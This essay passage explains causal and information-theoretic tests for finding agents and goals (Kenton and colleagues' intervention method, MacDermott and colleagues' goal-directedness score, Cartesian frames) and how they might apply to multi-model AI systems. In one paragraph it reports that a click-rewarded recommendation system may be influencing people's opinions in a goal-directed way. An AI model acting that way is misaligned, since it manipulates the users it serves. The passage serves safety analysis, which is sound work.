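This approach measures how well a proposed boundary separates two parts of a process. It needs a probability distribution over histories but not a list of options, and the result can depend heavily on that distribution. If nobody tries to tamper with the worker's memory, the measured leak is zero, even if tampering would be easy. To find such a weakness, someone has to intervene in the system and see what happens.

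### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from interventions. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability

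0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, these two numbers swap. A mouse that has learned about the change now goes left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does not, so it isn't an agent.

The general method pairs each variable with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's move is its decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records which mechanism responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and the location of the cheese.

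A further test separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, its rule stops responding to the ice, so the position was only a means. The rule does respond to changes in how the mouse gets the cheese, as long as the mouse's move still has some effect, so the cheese is a goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal, and which of them belong to the same agent. The assumptions are strong. For example, agents must always respond optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change each mechanism in any way the proof requires.

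The method also exposed a gap in an earlier safety analysis of a content recommendation system that is rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts. Based on a diagram, the system appeared to have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the user model is built from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, which changes the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

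### What the test finds in trained models

A thermostat does not count as an agent under this test, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count, since the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. The training process of a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, also counts as an agent, but the finished program usually doesn't because it no longer adapts.

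Language models may be a different case. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can tell people that their actions have new consequences. One can also tell a language model, and it may act differently without further training. A trained worker might therefore pass the test when its instructions mention the change and fail when they don't.

The test could also fail to find the boundary around a single worker, because the procedure assigns all the decisions of agents that share a goal to one agent. Kenton and colleagues show this for a human and a robot assistant, and regard the result as an error. If the planner and both workers aim only at a working program, the procedure would probably treat them as one agent too. Cartesian frames can separate them because the modeller chooses the boundary.

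In another example, a learning system has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how good they will be. Their goals differ, so the test finds two agents, but it finds only one when the system is described with fewer variables. Both descriptions are accurate at their own level of detail, much as a company and its departments can each have a frame.

The causal test gives a yes-or-no result, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. It is based on how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The prediction allows for any level of competence, so an imperfect agent can still count as goal-directed.

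Take a mouse that can always see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that move a probability of 0.8, and a random guess gives each move 0.5. The average gain in the natural logarithm of the probability is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal that the system cannot affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same goal, when reversed, predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

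Unlike frames, this measure gives a number for how far a worker behaves as if it wanted the program fixed. It still requires a causal model and a choice of which variables count as decisions.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the variables in the model. If a modeller leaves out a goal, for example, the procedure may label one of that goal's causes as the goal instead. Abel and colleagues extend this point to every part of agency and ask whether agency belongs to a system by itself. They argue philosophically, drawing on earlier technical results, and prove no new theorem.

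Goals are perhaps the clearest case of a property that behaviour alone doesn't determine. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° behaves exactly like something that wants 20°, and a rock rolling downhill behaves like something that wants to reach the bottom. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as preferring explanations that help predict behaviour. Deciding whether a system adapts also requires a principle. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs may count as adaptive, or as unchanging because the rule stays the same.

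If this is right, the planner, workers and tool have no single correct boundary, and it is reasonable to describe them with three tables. The boundaries can still differ in usefulness. A company that wants to know which model wrote a bad patch needs the first table, and a user deciding whether to trust the product needs the third. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive usefulness as one possible criterion.

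### No use on a trained system so far

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have used Chu spaces or Cartesian frames to analyse a trained AI system. Among the closest alternatives, MacDermott and colleagues ran their algorithms in small experiments, and Waites's language has a working compiler that connects real language models.

A first attempt with frames could be small. For the system with the planner and workers, an engineer could replace each part with a script that carries out one of its two options. Running all 32 combinations would fill in the tables and show whether the four worlds are detailed enough. If a combination led to an outcome that none of the four describes, such as a half-installed patch, the engineer would have to add a world.

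Putting the real models back would be harder. They might produce different results in the same circumstances, but a frame allows only one world per entry, so the engineer would have to add columns for the randomness or extend the theory with probabilities. Even then, the experiment would cover only the options someone had thought to script.
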